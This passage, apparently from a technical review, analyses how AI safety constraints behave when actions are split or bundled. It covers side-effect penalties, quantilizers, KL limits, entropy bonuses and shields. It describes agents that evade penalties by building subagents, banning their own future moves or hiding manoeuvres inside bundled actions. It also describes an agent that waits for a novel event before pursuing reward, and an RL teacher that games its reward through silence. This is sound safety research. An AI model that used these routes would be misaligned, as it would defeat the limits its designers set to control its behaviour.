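Turner replied that driving someone somewhere in the normal way is one kind of action, and that the ordinary penalty is too harsh on it. Turner expected the paperclip unit to keep this from being a general problem, and suggested that an agent could work in a laboratory, where doing nothing is safe. Turner also conceded that needing a different part of the design to answer each objection should make people hesitate. Krakovna's argument is stronger, because the bundle gives the right answer only because the designer already knows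 that the trip as a whole is harmless and that steering must not stop. A general penalty was meant to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

A penalty can also miss real side effects when doing nothing (the no-op) is dangerous. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that spills coffee in a car on a winding road. Doing nothing would wreck the car, so the spill adds nothing to the penalty. The spill does count if the designer compares the whole trip with leaving the car parked. But Lindner and colleagues point out that an agent may take over from a human driver when the car is already moving. Doing nothing from the moment it takes over would also cause a crash, so bundling the rest of the trip does not provide a safe comparison.

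### A test that assumes small actions

Turner's reply to Krakovna relied partly on "intent verification", a separate test in the 2018 post. An agent under a penalty has reasons to game it, for example by delaying an effect until after the period the penalty covers, or by building a device that disguises its gains in ability. Turner reasoned that such manoeuvres do not help the agent achieve its main goal, so the test requires every action other than the no-op to leave the agent better able to achieve that goal than doing nothing would. An action that fails gets a penalty of 1.01, which is enough to rule it out.

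The test weakens when the designer bundles actions. Suppose three actions improve the prospects of the main goal by 2, 0 and 3, and the middle one builds the disguising device. The middle action fails on its own, but the bundle improves them by 5 and passes. Turner acknowledged that the test assumes fine-grained actions. An agent could hide the manoeuvre inside a useful action such as "go to the store and buy food".

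For coarse actions, Turner suggested that the agent consider only the plan that would best serve its main goal if there were no penalty, and follow it until its impact became too large. An agent restricted in this way cannot add a manoeuvre, but it also cannot take a longer route around a vase, which is the kind of behaviour that side-effect penalties are meant to encourage.

Bundling actions can cancel the changes in attainable utility and hide the useless step at the same time, so intent verification cannot make up for the leniency that Cohen found.

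### Restricting future actions

Attainable utility depends on what the agent could do next, so it also depends on the list of available actions. *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that an agent can evade a penalty on changes in attainable utility by restricting its own future actions.

In one of Stuart Armstrong's examples, a robot earns its reward at a blue button eight steps away. The penalty depends on how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. The robot starts seven steps from the red button, passes within three steps of it and ends seven steps away. If reaching the red button is worth 1, with a discount of 0.8 per step, the value of being able to reach it rises from 0.21 to 0.51 and falls back to 0.21. The rise and fall add up to a penalty of 0.60 for the walk.

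Now suppose the robot can first ban itself from moving south, toward the red button, for the next 31 turns. It receives a one-time penalty of 0.21 for giving up that ability. After that, it would have to wait for the ban to end before reaching the red button, wherever it stood, so the walk adds no further penalty. The robot takes the same steps as before, none of them south, but its total penalty falls from 0.60 to 0.21.

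Bundling reduces the penalty further. A single action, "walk to the blue button", starts and ends seven steps from the red button and incurs no penalty, as in Cohen's example. A designer who replaces the robot's steps with such bundled actions also prevents it from changing course partway, a restriction much like the one the robot would choose for itself.

Armstrong traced the problem to the part of the penalty that finds the agent's best course of action. A penalty that depended only on states of the world would give the agent no reason to shorten its list of available actions. But this solution depends on how the designer describes the situation. They can represent the ban on moving south as a shorter list of actions or as a new state in which the action "south" does nothing. Under the second description, the list never changes, but the robot still has a reason to enter the new state.

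An agent can also delegate its behaviour to another machine, so that the behaviour no longer appears among its own actions. Armstrong describes an agent that builds a second robot and programs it to do nothing for two turns, then do whatever serves the first agent's goal. While the second robot is being built and switched on, it does not affect the first agent's ability to reach the red button, so the single-step penalty is zero. After that, the first agent takes only no-ops, which are never penalised, while the second robot pursues its goal. In effect, the agent has bundled all its later behaviour into the action of switching on the robot.

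Rollouts do not necessarily prevent this. If the rollout follows a fixed policy, the first agent can program the second robot to behave well as long as the first agent appears to follow that policy, and to act freely otherwise. Inaction rollouts restrict the second robot more, because the first agent really is doing nothing and the second robot cannot tell the simulation from reality. Naiff and Goel add that the evasion does not work against penalties on features of the world, such as air pressure or share prices, because those change in the same way no matter which agent acts.

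### Which charges add up

Splitting or bundling actions can change the total penalty, depending on what the designer does to each change before adding them up. If the changes keep their signs, the middle terms in (v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + (v₃ − v₂) cancel and leave v₃ − v₀. Taking absolute values first can prevent this. The table applies four rules to Cohen's path and to a steady fall, with each comparison starting where the previous one ended.

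| Charge for each action | 10, 4, 4, 10 in three actions | The same in one action | 10, 8, 6, 4 in three actions | The same in one action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed change | 0 | 0 | −6 | −6 |
| Decreases only | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Absolute change | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Squared change | 72 | 0 | 12 | 36 |

Relative reachability counts only decreases, while attainable utility preservation counts absolute changes. Both give the same total penalty however the actions are grouped, provided each value moves in only one direction, as with the two vases. If a value reverses direction, splitting can raise the total. A designer might square the changes to discourage large impacts, but then the total depends on the grouping even when a value falls steadily, because splitting a large change into smaller ones reduces the penalty.

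*All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) builds a penalty that telescopes. If dₜ is the distance between the actual state and the baseline state at step *t*, the charge for that step is γdₜ₊₁ − dₜ. Discounting the charges and adding them over *T* steps gives:

(γd₁ − d₀) + γ(γd₂ − d₁) + … + γᵀ⁻¹(γd_T − d_T₋₁) = γᵀd_T − d₀

The agent normally starts at the baseline, so its starting distance d₀ is 0 and the total penalty depends only on its final distance. A designer can group the steps in any way without changing the total, provided that a bundle of *k* steps uses γᵏ instead of γ, as options do for ordinary rewards.

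This invariance means that temporary harm goes unpenalized. An agent that locks someone in a room and releases them before the end receives no net penalty, and an agent penalized for rescuing someone can cancel that penalty by undoing the rescue. A penalty that depends only on the start and end of a bundle cannot both give the same total for every grouping and penalize harm that the agent later reverses.

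A designer who wants both has to measure the penalty inside the bundle. Turner's triangle-inequality argument separates the interval at which the designer measures the penalty from the actions the agent chooses. If the designer measures once a second, using inaction rollouts that share an end point and a fixed scale, Cohen's path gets a penalty of 12 whether the agent chose three times or once, as long as the value is still at 4 at one of the measurements. The agent then needs a model that predicts what would happen if it stopped partway through a bundled action, even one it cannot interrupt in practice.

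## Limits on departing from a trusted policy

A side-effect penalty compares the agent's behaviour with doing nothing, but doing nothing is unsafe when the agent is steering a car. A designer can instead compare the behaviour with a reference policy, a trusted way of choosing actions, such as imitating a careful driver. The agent looks for higher reward but must stay close to the reference policy. Whether this limit holds when actions are split or bundled depends on how the designer measures closeness.

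### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor proposed one such limit, the quantilizer. It ranks actions by expected utility and samples from the best fraction *q* of the reference distribution, instead of taking the best action. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, explains that the agent imitates the reference policy when *q* = 1 and becomes an ordinary maximizer, restricted to actions that the reference policy might take, as *q* approaches 0.

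These limits are meant to reduce harms that the agent's goal doesn't account for. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of an agent that tries to make money on the stock market without caring whether it causes a crash.

Let D(a) be the probability that the reference policy takes action *a*, and P(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. The quantilizer drops every action outside the top fraction and scales up the rest by 1/*q*, so P(a) is never more than D(a)/*q*. If c(a) is the harm that an action does, and is never negative, then:

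Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q)·c(a) = (1/q) · Σ D(a)c(a)

The expected harm is therefore at most 1/*q* times what the reference policy would cause. With *q* = 0.1 the factor is 10, and with *q* = 0.01 it is 100. The bound holds even if the designer does not know what the harm is or which actions cause it.

Taylor also proved that no rule with the same guarantee achieves higher expected utility. The guarantee has to hold even if a single action causes all of the harm, so a rule that satisfies it can choose each action at most 1/*q* times as often as the reference policy does. A quantilizer achieves the highest expected utility possible within that limit by choosing the highest-ranked actions at the maximum rate.

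The proof assumes that the harm is non-negative. If the goal also leaves out large benefits, the reference policy may look harmless on average only because its hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, and a quantilizer could keep the harms without the benefits. Carey shows that a weaker guarantee holds if the hidden benefits have an upper limit. If hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.

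### Six choices in place of one

Suppose the agent makes *n* choices in a row and quantilizes each of them. The probability of a whole plan is the product of the probabilities of its steps, and each step can be up to 1/*q* times as likely as under the reference policy. So:

P(a₁, …, aₙ) ≤ D(a₁, …, aₙ) / qⁿ

If an agent quantilizes each of *n* steps separately, the bound on its expected harm weakens from 1/*q* to (1/*q*)ⁿ times the trusted policy's expected harm. With *q* = 0.1 and six steps, the factor is a million. If the agent treats the whole plan as one action and quantilizes once, the factor stays at 10.

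The weaker bound reflects a real difference in risk. Suppose the reference policy chooses evenly among ten moves at each of the six steps, so it makes any given sequence of moves one time in a million. Suppose also that the sequence made up of the highest-ranked move at each step causes a disaster. An agent that quantilizes each step, choosing only from the top tenth of moves, will cause the disaster every time. An agent that quantilizes whole plans picks at random from the best 100,000, so it causes the disaster at most one time in 100,000.

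These two agents behave differently, so the example does more than describe one behaviour in two ways. The same gap also appears when a designer uses 1/*q* as a limit on a fixed behaviour. An agent that always makes the top move stays within a limit of 10 at every step but exceeds a limit of 10 on the whole plan by a factor of 100,000.

A limit on how far an agent's complete plans can depart from a reference policy does not imply the same limit on each step. Suppose the reference policy turns left half the time and, after a left turn, takes some action 1% of the time. The agent turns left only 1% of the time but then always takes that action. After a left turn, the action is 100 times as likely as under the reference policy, yet no complete plan is more than twice as likely.

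To keep the total factor at 10 across *n* separate choices, a designer has to use a much larger fraction at each one, the *n*th root of 0.1. The agent would sample from the top 68% at each of six steps, or the top 97.7% at each of a hundred. Such an agent barely improves on the reference policy at any step. Quantilizing the whole plan lets the agent depart far from the reference policy at the one step where departing is useful. A running allowance can do the same if the agent tracks the product of the fractions it has used and never lets it fall below 0.1.

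Quantilizing whole plans takes more samples than quantilizing each step. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post, describes a simple approximation in which a model trained on human actions proposes several outputs and the agent returns the best. Taking the best of ten makes any output at most ten times as likely as it was under the model, which is the same guarantee as *q* = 0.1. Doing this at each of six steps can find a one-in-a-million plan with only 60 samples, while sampling complete plans would take about a million. The stepwise method can find such a rare plan with so few samples because it doesn't keep the tenfold limit for the plan as a whole.

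The agent must also follow the whole plan it chose. If it chooses a plan from the top tenth, carries out the first step and then quantilizes again over the remaining steps, the factors multiply as before.

### Harms that add up and harms that do not

MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. In one of Taylor's examples, an agent plays two games, and in each it names a number between 0 and 1 and gains that much. The reference policy picks both numbers uniformly at random, and *q* is 12.5%. An agent that quantilizes each game separately always names two numbers above 0.875. An agent that quantilizes the two games together picks at random from the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. If all harm comes from pairs with both numbers above 0.875, the first agent causes 64 times as much harm as the reference policy, and the second causes 8 times as much.

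Quantilizing each game separately keeps the factor of 1/*q* if the total harm is the sum of a separate harm from each game and earlier choices don't affect later games. If the reference policy causes an expected harm of 0.01 in each of six games, or 0.06 in total, a 0.1-quantilizer causes an expected harm of at most 0.1 in each and 0.6 in total. An agent that can steer itself into more dangerous situations may cause far more harm at the sixth step, even if the total is still the sum of the harms at each step.

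Taylor warned against assuming that the total harm from a series of actions is the sum of the harms from each one. Suppose a program buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy does each half the time. Another computer records the trades as ones and zeros, then runs the record as software once it has a million digits. By choosing the right minutes to sell, the program could write dangerous software. Each trade would be only twice as likely as under the reference policy, and no trade would do any harm by itself. Taylor did not expect a real quantilizer to do this, but the example shows that a limit on each action can fail to prevent harm that comes only from the sequence.

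Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, completed a version for Markov decision processes, in which earlier choices do affect later ones. It assumes an unknown, non-negative penalty for each state, whose expected discounted average under the reference policy is at most 1. Let Z(s) be the share of time a policy spends in state *s*, with later steps counting for less. The agent maximizes:

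expected reward − η · maxₛ ( Z_agent(s) / Z_reference(s) )

The maximum appears because the agent prepares for the worst case, in which the whole penalty falls on the state it over-visits most. If the reference policy spends 1% of its time in a hazardous area and the agent spends 5%, the penalty could be 100 in that area and zero elsewhere, so the agent's average penalty could be as high as 5. The constant η sets how much weight this worst case gets.

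This version handles splitting well because it compares shares of time rather than multiplying ratios. If a designer cuts every step in half, with the agent in the same state for both halves, and replaces the discount with its square root, every share of time stays the same. But the states have to record whatever makes the behaviour harmful, which in the share-trading case would have to include the digits written so far. Kosoy showed that a computer can find the best policy exactly in polynomial time.

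### Tests on whole demonstrations

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards, treating a whole policy as one action. A car that had to climb a hill earned reward for moving right, a hopping robot for leaning forward, and a pinball player for the game's score, even when it scored by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers were neural networks trained to imitate the best fraction of complete human demonstrations, from collections of 901, 3,835 and 380.

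In all three tasks, an agent trained to maximize the flawed reward earned a lot of it but did badly at the real task. The quantilizers did better than that agent. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 also clearly beat plain imitation at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two tasks. Pinball was the only task where the theoretical guarantee applied, so the results don't follow the theory closely. LessWrong's *Quantilization* calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

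### From the largest ratio to the average

A quantilizer limits the largest ratio between the agent's probabilities and the reference policy's. KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio instead:

KL(P‖D) = Σ P(a) · log( P(a) / D(a) )

If the reference policy tosses a fair coin and the agent chooses heads 90% of the time, the KL divergence is 0.37 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). Swapping the two policies gives 0.51 nats, so the order matters. The forum post *renyi divergence as a secondary objective* points out that both limits belong to the family of Rényi divergences, with KL at order 1 and the quantilizer's limit at order infinity.

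Averaging weakens the limit on rare disasters. Suppose the reference policy does something terrible one time in a billion. A 0.1-quantilizer does it at most one time in 100 million. An agent that does it 1% of the time, and otherwise follows the reference policy, has a KL divergence of only 0.15. According to the same post, every order below infinity has this weakness.

In return, KL divergence adds up exactly. Suppose the agent chooses *a* and then *b*. The probability of the pair is P(a)·P(b|a), where P(b|a) is the probability of *b* given *a*, and the same holds for D. The logarithm turns the product into a sum:

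log( P(a,b) / D(a,b) ) = log( P(a) / D(a) ) + log( P(b|a) / D(b|a) )

Averaging both sides over the agent's choices gives the chain rule:

KL(pair) = KL(first choice) + average over *a* of KL(second choice given *a*)

If the environment responds between the two choices, the probabilities of its responses are the same for both policies and cancel. Applying the rule repeatedly shows that the divergence of a whole plan is the expected sum of the divergences at its steps. In the example with ten possible moves, always making the same move has a divergence of 2.3 at each step and 13.8 over six steps. Treated as a single plan, the six steps have a reference probability of one in a million, which also gives a divergence of 13.8. Grouping the steps in pairs, or as one step and then five, gives the same total.

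### Carrying the reference policy over

The chain rule requires the reference policy to behave the same way in the new action space, so the reference probability of a bundle has to be the product of the reference probabilities of its steps. If a designer instead lists 50 useful plans and gives each a reference probability of 2%, always choosing one particular plan has a divergence of 3.9, although the same movements had a divergence of 13.8 before they were bundled.

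Discounting needs the same care here as with options, because it can make a bundle count for more than its separate steps. If each step counts for 0.9 times as much as the one before, the six divergences of 2.3 add up to 10.8. If the steps are bundled, the full 13.8 counts at the start unless the designer applies the discount inside the bundle.

Merging different actions under one label can lower the divergence but never raise it. Suppose a robot's reference policy nudges a vase half of the time, gently or hard with equal probability, and otherwise leaves it alone. The agent also nudges it half of the time, but always hard. If gentle and hard nudges have separate labels, the divergence is 0.35. If they share one label, it is zero, and the change does not count against the limit. By the chain rule, the full divergence equals the divergence between the labels plus the average divergence within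 each label. Merging removes the second part, which is never negative, so it cannot raise the total.

Duplicating an action does no damage if the designer splits the action's reference probability among the copies. An agent that splits its own choices in the same proportions has the same divergence as before. Always picking one copy would increase its divergence, but the agent has no reason to do that.

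### A cap on each step

An agent's total departure from the trusted policy does not depend on how its actions are grouped, but the total allowed by a per-step cap does. A cap of 0.02 is tight for a single choice. If the trusted policy tosses a fair coin, the agent can raise the probability of heads to just under 60%. Over 500 steps, the same cap allows a total of 10. Splitting each step into ten and keeping the cap raises the allowed total to 100, while bundling all 500 steps into one lowers it to 0.02.

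A divergence of 10 nats from the reference policy is large. If the reference policy does something with probability *p*, an agent that always does it has a divergence of at least log(1/*p*), so 10 nats are enough to make a one-in-22,000 behaviour certain. To get the same protection however actions are grouped, a designer has to limit the total divergence across all actions, as with a budget for repeated small risks.

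### When the reference policy is a learned imitator

Limiting the total departure from the reference policy solves the grouping problem, but it does not make a poor reference policy safe. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents whose reference policy is a program trained to predict what trusted people would do. Such a program's predictions are uncertain in situations missing from its training data, so it gives some probability to actions those people would never take.

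An agent can be close to the imitator but far from the people it imitates. Suppose the people never press a certain button, but the imitator assigns a 1% probability to pressing it. The divergence of the people from the imitator is only 0.01. An agent that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from the imitator but infinite divergence from the people, because it sometimes presses the button.

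The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that considers every computer program as an explanation of the people's behaviour and gives shorter programs more weight. For each program that fits the data, there is another that behaves identically until some new event happens and then pursues the agent's reward by any means. The second program fits the data equally well because the event has never happened. If it is 20 bits longer, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight. An agent that switches to pursuing its reward after the event therefore has a total divergence from the imitator of at most 20 bits, or 13.9 nats, however long it runs.

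More training data helps very little. It can show that the people behave well after the events it contains, but simple new events keep occurring, and the agent can wait for one. By the chain rule, the agent uses none of its budget if it imitates the reference policy while it waits.

A cap on each step might not prevent the switch. Suppose the imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to switching at each step, and a high probability to the new behaviour continuing once it has begun. An agent that switches with probability 0.2% at each step has a divergence of about 0.013 per step, within the cap of 0.02, but has a 63% chance of switching over 500 steps.

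Cohen and colleagues also considered total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. It does worse than KL divergence, even when the reference policy is the trusted people themselves. Moving 1% of probability onto a plan adds 0.01 to the distance whether the reference policy often follows that plan or never does, so the agent moves it onto whichever plan has the highest reward. They prove that only reward-maximizing actions become more likely under such a limit. A finite KL limit, by contrast, prevents the agent from doing anything that is impossible under the reference policy.

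Total variation distance also depends on how actions are grouped. The table shows three measures for the agent that always picks the same move out of ten equally likely ones.

| Measure | Six actions | One bundled action |
|---|---|---|
| Largest ratio of probabilities for any action | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| KL divergence, summed | 13.8 | 13.8 |
| Total variation distance, summed | 5.4 | just under 1 |

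### The silent teacher

To test whether the theory mattered in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in written conversations. Mixtral, a language model, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward depended on how positive each of the student's replies sounded. They first tried the usual method, a fixed penalty for diverging from the reference policy at each token (a word or part of a word). Either the agent ignored the penalty once it found a high-reward strategy, or the penalty was so strong that the agent learned nothing. They then limited the total divergence to 10 or 20 nats for each conversation of 256 tokens.

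The agent, acting as the teacher, learned to say nothing, because its silence tended to produce an empty reply from the student, which counted as neutral and earned a reward of 0.5. It used most of its budget in the first few turns. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing used almost none of the budget. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit more rewards into each conversation. When another language model compared transcripts, it chose the untrained Mixtral over the 10-nat agent 85% of the time and over the 20-nat agent 89% of the time.

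Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats, and more frequent with 20. The average per token was therefore a poor guide to how far the agent had departed from ordinary conversation, and they advise designers to think in terms of total divergence.

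They also doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly responded to a student with silence. If they are right, the agent diverged from real teachers by more than the 10 nats separating it from Mixtral. The experiment supports the claim that an agent can push an imitator into a simple pattern while diverging little from it. But silence is simple whether or not it maximizes reward, so the experiment does not test the theory's claim that reward-maximizing behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward.

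The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted people and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. It uses the remaining probability to ask for help. If the set includes the true model, the agent's divergence from this imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people, so limiting the first also limits the second. In 2024, nobody had a practical way to build such an imitator.

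Pessimism does depend on how actions are grouped, but splitting them makes the limit stricter. Suppose one model gives two steps probabilities of 50% and 10%, and another gives them 10% and 50%. Both models give the pair a probability of 5%. A pessimist who judges the pair as one action uses that 5%, while one who judges each step separately uses the lower probability, 10%, both times and gets 1% for the pair. Always taking both steps therefore has a divergence of 3.0 when they are bundled and 4.6 when they are split, as long as the set of plausible models does not change between steps.

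### KL penalties in 2025 and 2026

Developers still use KL penalties to train language models. *Q♯* (2025) describes the standard method, in which the model maximizes its total reward while staying close to a reference model from an earlier stage of training. The paper calls the penalty critical because it helps keep the model from exploiting flaws in the reward and losing earlier skills.

A penalty can also determine which policy the agent learns. Many policies may earn the same reward, but *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a KL penalty of any positive strength leaves only one optimal policy. If a designer regroups the steps, keeps the same behaviours available and carries over the reference policy, the undiscounted total penalty does not change, so the optimal behaviour should not change either.

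*Provable Benefits of Regularization* (2026) gives an exact formula for how far a policy falls short of the optimal policy, counting both reward and penalty. The shortfall equals the strength of the penalty times the policy's expected total KL divergence from the optimal policy. By the chain rule for KL divergence, this shortfall is also the same whether actions are split or bundled.

Some recent work compares the states that two policies visit instead of the actions they take. *PDM* (2026) trains two policies for legged robots together. One tracks a recorded motion, the other performs a task, and a KL penalty keeps each close to the states that the other visits. If the penalties are too strong, the policies visit matching states but neither completes its task. A distribution over states also merges the visits by leaving out their order. The divergence can therefore be zero for two robots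 that pass through the same states in opposite orders, so this kind of penalty cannot replace a limit on whole sequences.

### Bonuses for varied choices

Many designers reward an agent for the entropy of its choices, a measure of how evenly it spreads them. This keeps the agent exploring and can make it more robust. The bonus at each state is τ times the entropy, where τ, the temperature, sets its strength:

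entropy = −Σ P(a) · log P(a) = log n − KL(P‖even choice)

An entropy bonus is a KL penalty for departing from a uniform choice among *n* actions, plus a reward of τ·log *n*. That reward grows with the number of action labels, which explains the distortion that Mohammadpour and colleagues found.

In their example of a short path and a longer one through a second state with *n* actions, both paths earn the same reward *r*. The agent spreads its choices evenly at the second state and collects a bonus of τ·log *n* there. At the first state, the best policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(value/τ), so the short path has the probability:

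exp(r/τ) / [ exp(r/τ) + exp((r + τ·log n)/τ) ] = 1/(1 + n)

The temperature cancels when the rewards are equal, so lowering it doesn't help. If the short path earned 3τ more than the long one, about 20 duplicate actions would cancel its advantage. If the objective instead used a KL penalty for departing from an even choice in each state, without the extra log *n*, then with equal rewards the short path would keep a probability of one half however many duplicates the designer added.

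Loops make the problem worse. Suppose an agent loses 1 unit of reward at every step and can either leave or take one of *n* actions that return it to the same state. With a temperature of 0.4 and no discounting, it leaves with probability 1 − *n*·exp(−2.5). With 12 loops, that is 1.5% per step. With 13, the bonuses exceed the reward lost by staying, and the total value has no upper limit.

### Dividing the bonus by its range

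To fix this, Mohammadpour and colleagues divide each state's bonus by its range (its largest possible value minus its smallest), which for entropy is log *n* in a state with *n* actions. The second state's bonus is then τ for any *n* above one. The first state has two actions, so its temperature becomes τ/log 2. This makes the long path exp(log 2) = 2 times as likely as the short one, so the short path's probability is one third regardless of *n*. In the loop example, the agent with 12 loops now leaves 98% of the time.

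The ordinary bonus is the same whether the agent makes two choices or picks from a list of complete paths, because entropy obeys a chain rule like KL divergence's. Rescaling the bonus loses this property. If a designer bundles each complete path into one action, the agent chooses once among *n* + 1 actions with equal rewards, and no rescaling can make one of them more likely than another.

| Actions at the second state | Ordinary bonus, two choices | Ordinary bonus, one choice | Rescaled bonus, two choices | Rescaled bonus, one choice |
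|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 9 | 10% | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| 99 | 1% | 1% | 33% | 1% |

Each column gives the probability of the short path. With the ordinary bonus, bundling choices doesn't change this probability, but duplicating actions does. The rescaled bonus prevents duplicates in one state from affecting choices in earlier states, but only while the choices stay separate. It doesn't correct for duplicates within a single state, so the agent still favours any place that several labels lead to.

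Mohammadpour and colleagues tested the rescaling in several settings. In the simplest, an agent crossed a grid between opposite corners, with a penalty of 1 per step. Each dimension of the grid added two actions. At a temperature of 0.4, the agent with the ordinary bonus took extremely long to arrive when the grid had more than six dimensions, and so more than 12 actions, as in the loop example. The rescaled agent did not have this problem.

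With a fixed temperature, rescaling did no harm on a standard set of simulated robot tasks and often improved performance. The tests also covered agents that adjust the temperature to reach a target entropy. A common rule sets this target to minus the number of action dimensions. For a one-dimensional action between −0.005 and 0.005, the target is −1, but the highest possible entropy is log 0.01, or about −4.6. The agent can never reach the target, so the temperature keeps rising and learning fails. Setting the target within the range of possible entropies avoids this.

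The last test was a molecule-building task, in which the number of available actions changes as the molecule grows. The rescaled agent built molecules with a higher median reward than the ordinary agent, and also beat a specialized method for finding varied solutions. The ordinary agent favoured partly built molecules with many possible next steps, as the agent in the first example favoured the state with many actions.

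The theory behind the rescaling covers bonuses that treat all actions alike, as entropy does. Mohammadpour and colleagues suggest that other bonuses may need to keep constant some quantity other than the range. Their agents also remained sensitive to the scale of the actions because other parts of the learning method depend on it, so the rescaling does not meet their requirement that changing units leave the policy unchanged.

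## Checks on states reached between decisions

A limit on departing from a reference policy can reduce harms that nobody has named. When a designer can name the harm, a simpler rule is to ban certain states, such as a car hitting a person or a tank overflowing. This rule involves no running total, but splitting or bundling actions can still change the verdict, because it depends on when the check runs.

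### What an end-of-action check misses

Suppose a simulated car drives at 20 m/s towards a person standing 30 m ahead. If each action lasts one second and the check runs at the end of each action, the car is 10 m short of the person at the first check and 10 m past them at the second, so neither check detects the collision. If each action lasts 0.1 seconds, the fifteenth check detects it.

If the behaviour stays the same and the old check times remain, splitting actions makes a check on the states reached between decisions stricter or leaves it unchanged. But replacing three-second actions with two-second ones moves the checks from 3, 6 and 9 seconds to 2, 4 and 6, so they miss an unsafe state that occurs only at 3 seconds.

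*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) defines safety by the states at decision times. In its main example, a player keeps a ball bouncing by deciding every 0.1 seconds whether to hit it. The ball is dead if it is within 1 cm of the ground and moving at 1 m/s or less. The player can hit it only at a height of 4 m or more, so a ball that dies between decisions cannot recover, and a later check will detect that it is dead.

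A rule against touching the ground would be harder to check. If the ball is 30 cm up and falling at 5 m/s at one decision, it lands about 0.06 seconds later. If it keeps 90% of its speed in the bounce, it is 21 cm up at the next decision, so checks made only at the two decisions miss the contact.

### Recording costs inside an option

The standard model of an option also omits the states visited along the way. It predicts the reward earned during the option, the state in which the option ends and how long it takes. Sutton and colleagues describe the basic method of learning this model as jumping from the start of the option to its end, "ignoring what happens along the way". A planner using the model cannot distinguish two routes to a hallway that take the same time and earn the same reward, even if one goes through a fire.

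A designer can add a safety cost to the model and discount it at each step inside the option, just as rewards are discounted. Suppose each unsafe step has a cost of 1, the discount factor γ is 0.9, and the second, third and fourth steps of a run are unsafe. Taken as separate steps, their discounted costs are 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 = 2.439. If the first three steps form an option, its cost is 1.71 and the fourth step adds 0.729, so the total is the same. If the designer instead adds up the costs inside the option without discounting them and multiplies the fourth step's cost by 0.9 only once, the total is 2.9.

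In *Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov (2026) train a robot whose upper level picks a subgoal every *k* steps. The upper level estimates cost by adding up the costs on the way to each subgoal and applying the discount once per subgoal. With a discount of 0.99, a cost 100 steps away counts for 0.90 when *k* is 10 but only 0.37 when *k* is 1. The agent uses this estimate to enforce a limit meant for the undiscounted total, which does not depend on *k*.

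Discounting also works poorly when the agent must never enter a certain state. With γ = 0.9, a crash 50 steps away counts only about 0.005 times as much as an immediate one. The designer can instead record a flag that shows whether any step inside the option was unsafe. A bundle's flag is on if any of its parts has its flag on, so the result doesn't depend on how the steps are grouped.

The option safety value that Ascari and colleagues use is a probabilistic version of this flag. They calculate it one step at a time:

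safety(s, o) = E[ p(s, a) · ( β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · safety(s′, o) ) ]

Here p(s, a) is the probability that the next action is safe, and β(s′) is the probability that the option then ends. They prove that if an option always ends within *N* steps, repeating this calculation at most *N* times gives the exact value from any starting guess. An agent without a model of its environment can estimate the value from the steps it observes, but the result is not exact.

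Their shield multiplies each option's probability by its safety and rescales the results, so the agent's behaviour still depends on how actions are grouped. Suppose an agent turns left or right with equal probability, and every move is safe after a left turn but only 50% safe after a right turn. A shield on single actions changes nothing, because both turns are safe in themselves and all the moves after a right turn are equally risky. The agent therefore stays safe 75% of the time. If each turn and the following move form one option, the shielded agent turns left two times in three and stays safe 83% of the time.

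The safety value also covers only the option itself. An option that ends just before an unavoidable crash can count as perfectly safe.

### Interrupting an option

An agent regains some control if it can interrupt its options. After each primitive action, it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is better. Sutton and colleagues prove that these switches never lower the expected value from any state. In one example, an agent that crosses an open space by travelling between landmarks needs 600 steps if it completes every option and 474 if it can interrupt them. The best route using primitive actions takes 425.

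If the value includes safety costs, the agent can abandon an option that has become dangerous. But the theorem concerns total value, so the agent may also switch to a more dangerous option that earns enough extra reward. In the landmark example, the agent saves time by cutting corners. If the landmarks were there to guide it around a pit, a shortcut could take it into the pit. A designer who has tested each option only from the previous landmark does not know whether the option is safe when it starts from the point where the agent switches.

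Interruption can also come too late. A controller driving a car at 20 m/s can abandon its option one metre from a wall, but the car will still hit the wall.

### Shielding and safe continuations

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) describe a shield that allows an action only if the agent can still stay safe afterwards, whatever the environment does. They give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge.

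To build the shield, the designer makes a simplified model of the environment and treats the environment as an opponent. An algorithm starts with all the states that are not themselves unsafe. It repeatedly removes any state where every action might lead outside the set, until no such states remain. The remaining states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly the actions certain to keep the agent inside it.

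The main example is a water tank that must stay below 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in each second, while 0 to 1 litre flows out. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening it could therefore add 6 litres before the controller can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

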